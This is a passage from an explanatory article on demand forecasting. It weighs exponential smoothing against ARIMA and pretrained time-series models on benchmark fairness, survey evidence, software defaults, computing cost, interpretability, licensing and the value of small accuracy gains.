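Benchmarks can also overstate the advantage of new methods by running the old ones badly. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave the statistical methods only the last 1,000 observations and limited seasonal cycles to 200 observations, too few for the daily cycle in five-minute data, which has 288. AutoETS also had no access to prices, weather or holidays, which Chronos-2 could use. The missing inputs explain only part of the gap, because on the 42 tasks with such time-varying inputs, Chronos-2 scored 47.0 with them and still scored 40.9 without them.

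A more basic objection is to using a single automatic ETS model as the classical benchmark. On the M4 sample, averaging three classical methods removed most of TimesFM-3's lead. A firm that already runs ETS can make the test fairer by adding ARIMA and Theta and comparing the average of the three forecasts with a pretrained model's.

Data from ordinary companies are the scarcest. Twenty of the fev-bench tasks come from retail, mostly from public contests run by chains such as Walmart, Rossmann and the Ecuadorian grocer Favorita, and only three of the twenty are monthly. The benchmark includes nothing like a manufacturer with 3,000 products, four years of monthly orders and a few large customers. M4 contains no intermittent series, so it doesn't represent demand at a spare-parts warehouse. The spare-parts trial by Chin and colleagues is a rare exception because it used live company orders.

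In the retail tasks, the value of extra information varied greatly between firms. Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha with and without this information. Adding planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the error by 43% on daily sales at Rossmann's drugstores. Adding prices and calendar events changed it by less than 2% in either direction on weekly and monthly M5 sales at Walmart. The error rose in 11 of the 30 tasks with inputs known in advance. Rossmann's result is a strong reason to use a method that accepts promotions as inputs. ETS with regressors also accepts them, but nobody has yet published a comparison of it with t0-alpha on the same data.

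If a firm has never published its sales records, no foundation model has trained on them, so a test on withheld months avoids the contamination that is possible with any public benchmark.

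## Why businesses still use ETS

In most recent tests, automatic ARIMA, the best pretrained models, and averages of several methods forecast slightly better than a single automatic ETS model. Firms that still use ETS may have good reasons, such as cost or ease of explanation, or they may never have tried anything else.

### How common exponential smoothing is

Surveys show that exponential smoothing is common, but not how many firms select ETS models by an information criterion. In *Business forecasting methods*, Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 370 managers in 2020 and 2021 how often their firms used systematic methods, meaning statistics or machine learning applied to past data, with room for judgement. Only 28% answered "always", while 44% answered "rarely, if ever". In firms with more than 500 employees, 51% always used such methods, compared with 16% in firms with up to 100.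 The questionnaires went to more than 10,000 people, so fewer than 4% replied, and respondents were probably more interested in forecasting than the rest. Since the question covered systematic methods of every kind, at most about 56% of these firms used exponential smoothing more than rarely.

In *Supply Chain Forecasting*, Weller and Crone (2012) surveyed 200 demand planners at manufacturing firms. Exponential smoothing produced 32.1% of their statistical forecasts, ahead of simple and moving averages at 28.1% and naive forecasts at 15.4%. Regression with explanatory variables accounted for 6.9%, ARIMA for 3.5% and neural networks for 1.5%. Because 26% of final forecasts came from judgement alone, exponential smoothing produced roughly a quarter of all forecasts.

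Weller and Crone's survey is the best available evidence that smoothing is a standard method, but it is weak. It is fourteen years old and covers only manufacturers. Its category "exponential smoothing family" also includes a spreadsheet formula with α fixed at 0.2, which has little in common with automatic selection among fifteen models. Some answers may also be unreliable, because Weller and Crone suspected that several firms had entered their forecast accuracy when asked for their forecast error.

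### What the software does by default

Many programs offer exponential smoothing without choosing its form by AIC. The table compares some common defaults.

| Software | Models considered | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Excel, FORECAST.ETS | ETS(A,A,A) | Fixed form |
| R, ets() in forecast | Up to 15 ETS models | AICc |
| R, adam() in smooth | ETS models, by branch-and-bound search | AICc |
| Python, AutoETS in StatsForecast | ETS models with all three letters automatic | AICc |
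| BigQuery, AI.FORECAST | TimesFM | No choice of form |

Excel's function detects the length of the seasonal cycle but doesn't test whether the product needs a trend, and it never damps one. A planner who uses it for a two-year forecast therefore gets a straight-line trend for every product, which is a risky default. R's ets() function is safer in versions released since May 2015, which, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, exclude multiplicative trends by default. Older versions may still produce the explosive forecasts they found.

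Petropoulos and colleagues also name Forecast Pro, SAP APO and SAS among the commercial systems that include simple, Holt, Holt-Winters and damped-trend smoothing. A list of methods doesn't show how a system chooses between them, so before relying on an automatic setting, a buyer should find out whether it uses an information criterion, errors on withheld months or a fixed form. These can lead to different models for an item with two years of sales.

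Google Cloud's *The TimesFM model* describes a different approach in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, where a function forecasts with a built-in pretrained model and the user has nothing to train or manage. A 2025 version of the page, *TimesFM model*, recommends an ARIMA-based function for users who want more control. Google Research's *TimesFM* lists Google Sheets as another product that uses the model. If pretrained forecasts become a standard spreadsheet function, ETS will lose the advantage of already being on the planner's computer.

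### Seconds per series

ETS runs much faster than automatic ARIMA. *Foundation or Formula?* timed both, along with TimesFM-3, on 200 seasonal series of 96 months each. The last column scales the results up to a million series.

| Method | Hardware | Milliseconds per series | One million series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | One CPU core | 2.8 | 47 minutes |
| Theta | One CPU core | 9.1 | 2.5 hours |
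| AutoETS | One CPU core | 106.7 | 30 hours |
| AutoARIMA | One CPU core | 2,369.7 | 658 hours |
| TimesFM-3 | 12 CPU threads | 47.1 | 13 hours |
| TimesFM-3 | One consumer graphics card | 24.9 | 7 hours |

TimesFM-3 finished sooner than ETS here, but it used more hardware. If twelve cores shared the ETS work evenly, a million series would take about 2.5 hours, a fifth of the time TimesFM-3 needs on twelve threads. ETS on four or five cores would match the speed of TimesFM-3 on the graphics card, an NVIDIA GTX 1660 Ti. Newer cards are faster, and a cloud provider can use many at once. Google Cloud advertises forecasts for millions of series in minutes. Speed is therefore a good reason to choose ETS over ARIMA, but a weak reason to choose it over a pretrained model.

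How much faster ETS is than machine learning depends on the data. On monthly competition data, Petropoulos and colleagues measured computing times of 0.37 seconds per series for their eight-model ETS list, 4.3 seconds for a limited ARIMA search and 7.7 seconds for LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees. The LightGBM figure included training and a search for good settings, which a firm wouldn't repeat every month. The gap was much smaller on daily Walmart sales, where ETS took 0.42 seconds and an ensemble modelled on the M5 winner took 0.71.

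The differences in computing cost are small for most firms. At the $0.05 per CPU-hour that Petropoulos and colleagues assume, forecasting a million series costs about $1.50 with AutoETS and about $33 with AutoARIMA. A planner's hourly pay would cover either. ARIMA's running time can still be a nuisance when a firm has to finish its forecasts overnight, but the firm can rent more cores.

At Walmart's scale of a billion combinations of product and store, Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that each forecasting round costs $9,850 with the LightGBM ensemble, $8,400 with all the additive ETS models and $5,800 with their shorter list. Replacing the ensemble with the shorter list would save about $211,000 a year with weekly forecasts, or $1.5 million with daily ones. The shorter list was also very slightly more accurate than the ensemble in their test. But $1.5 million is tiny for a retailer of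 that size, and a small improvement in stock or availability would easily outweigh it.

### One product's history is enough

ETS forecasts each product from its own sales, so a firm can start with 50 products and add another without changing the forecasts for the rest. A machine-learning model trained across products needs a large, consistent collection of histories and someone to prepare it. For the monthly competition data, Petropoulos and colleagues cut the series into 8.8 million training samples and searched a grid of 240 combinations of settings.

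Pretrained models have largely removed this advantage, because they can also forecast from a single history without further training. Shchur and colleagues list easier use in production as one of the attractions of these models. ETS still uses less memory. It needs only a few numbers per product, while TimesFM-3 keeps about 1.3 GB loaded regardless of the number of products. The difference matters for a small device or an old planning system, but hardly for a modern server.

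All of these methods require records of past sales. Only half of the firms that Goodwin and colleagues surveyed kept a database of past sales, so the others would need to start keeping one before choosing between ETS and a neural network.

### Explaining and overriding a forecast

A planner can check an ETS forecast with a pocket calculator. For the seasonal product in the earlier example, a level of 205.7, a trend of 2.6 units a month and a December factor of 1.409 gave a forecast of 334 units for the next December.

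Suppose the planner knows that last year's growth came from new shops stocking the product, and that no more will follow. Setting the trend to zero lowers the December forecast to 290 and adjusts every other month to match. Overwriting only the December figure would leave the false trend in the remaining months. With TimesFM-3, the planner can change the inputs and see how the forecast changes, but *Foundation or Formula?* points out that there is nothing to inspect when the model forecasts poorly. In regulated industries, where a firm may have to justify its forecasts, that could matter more than a few percent of accuracy.

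The components show how a forecast was calculated, but not what caused the patterns in the data. A trend of 2.6 units a month could come from new shops, a price cut or a few lucky months. Automatic selection can also make the explanation less stable, because a product may have a trend in one month's model and none in the next.

Overriding a forecast is useful only if it improves the forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. In two case studies with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, *Light-touch forecasting* found that planners usually knew whether to move a forecast up or down and judged the size of downward changes well, but not the size of upward ones. A forecaster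 at an American medical equipment company told Goodwin and colleagues that two-thirds of the adjustments there were upward and generally increased the errors, while the downward ones reduced them significantly.

Being easy to adjust also leaves a method open to abuse. Some people told Goodwin and colleagues that forecasters changed a method's parameters, or the length of the sales history, until it produced the figure they wanted. Such changes are harder to spot than open adjustments to the forecast. A firm should store the original ETS forecast next to the final one, require a reason for each upward change, and compare the errors of both after a few months. Barely half of the organizations in the survey measured whether their adjustments helped.

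### Licence terms

Anyone can program the ETS equations, which researchers published decades ago, but the best pretrained models can come with licence restrictions. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* places the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, under a non-commercial licence. *Foundation or Formula?* quotes terms that require a separate licence for any "commercial or production activity". A business therefore can't use TimesFM-3 to order stock without that separate licence, even though the source code has a permissive one. IBM's pretrained model *ttm-r3* also has a non-commercial licence.

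These restrictions apply only to some pretrained forecasting models. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use of Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.5, and Chronos-2 was only slightly behind TimesFM-3 on fev-bench. Firms may also be able to pay for access to TimesFM-3 as a service. Jain and Sen (2026) announced in *TimesFM-3* on August 31 that the model would be available in BigQuery within weeks, presumably under Google's commercial terms. The licence is a reason to avoid the downloaded version of TimesFM-3, but not to stay with ETS.

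### Habit and installed software

A method's popularity in business forecasting is weak evidence of its quality. In Weller and Crone's survey, averages and naive forecasts together accounted for more of the statistical forecasts than exponential smoothing did. Firms keep using methods because they understand them, because they already have the software, or because nobody has time to test another.

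Buying better software doesn't always change this. IMD's *Demand for AI in demand planning* describes multinationals that invested heavily in planning systems, but whose planners preferred to build the plan in Excel and then upload it. The planners usually said that the systems lacked the information needed for a useful statistical plan. *Forecasting Practices in US Corporations*, a 1994 survey of 500 companies, had already found that managers knew more about quantitative methods than before but didn't use them more.

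When Goodwin and colleagues asked firms why they rarely or never used systematic methods, 52 of the 92 that answered said they were too small to employ or hire a specialist, and 40 said they didn't know the methods. Only five expected the forecasts to be too inaccurate. Automatic ETS is a good first step for such firms because it needs neither a specialist nor new data, and their current alternative is a manager's guess rather than TimesFM-3.

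### Retailers and information from other products

The strongest case against ETS comes from large retailers. Petropoulos and colleagues, who favour simple methods, acknowledge that leading retailers have adopted machine learning and that field tests have shown gains in accuracy. They also cite a data science director at Walmart Labs, who warned that running many models could become too great a computing burden, and forecasters writing about Target's system, who were willing to give up a little accuracy for lower cost and easier explanation. These remarks show that big retailers weigh cost against accuracy, but they don't show how much any of them gained by replacing ETS.

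Retailers have information that ordinary ETS does not use. Jain and Sen give the example of an ice cream seller. Sales of cones and syrup, the number of shop visitors, the weather forecast and next month's promotions all help to predict ice cream sales, and TimesFM-3 accepts all of them as inputs. In their illustration, the model learns from past promotions to raise its forecast by about 20% on each planned promotion day, while a forecast from past sales alone misses every increase. ETS with a regressor could capture the promotions too, but it fits each product separately, so it cannot estimate the effect for a new product that has never had a promotion. A model trained across products can estimate it from similar products.

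Manufacturers often lack the data needed for forecasting models that use extra inputs. In 2012, the planners in Weller and Crone's survey could usually get their own firm's orders and shipments, but customers shared data with them only between "rarely" and "sometimes" on average. Shop sales and promotion plans for individual accounts were among the least available, and most of what customers did share arrived by email. The ability to use extra inputs gives a model no advantage over ETS when the planner has none of them. Data sharing has probably improved since then, so a firm should check what data it can get now before ruling out models that use it.

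### What a small gain is worth

Safety stock is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the forecast errors, so errors that are 4% smaller allow about 4% less safety stock at the same service level. For the planner in the earlier example, who held 28 units of safety stock, that saves about one unit, though it may save nothing if the supplier ships in cases of twelve.

Across a whole firm, the savings can still be worthwhile. A firm with $10 million in safety stock and a holding cost of 20% a year would save $80,000 annually by cutting that stock by 4%. That would pay for the computing many times over, but not for a team of data scientists. A firm with $1 billion in safety stock would save $8 million, enough to pay for the team.

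An average gain of 4% can also include much larger gains where errors are expensive, such as in promotion weeks, or where extra inputs help a lot, as they did at Rossmann. However, the spare-parts trial by Chin and colleagues showed that accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a method. Before replacing ETS, a firm can replay past orders with each set of forecasts, as they did. It should adjust the safety stock until both methods give the same service, then compare the cost of the stock.
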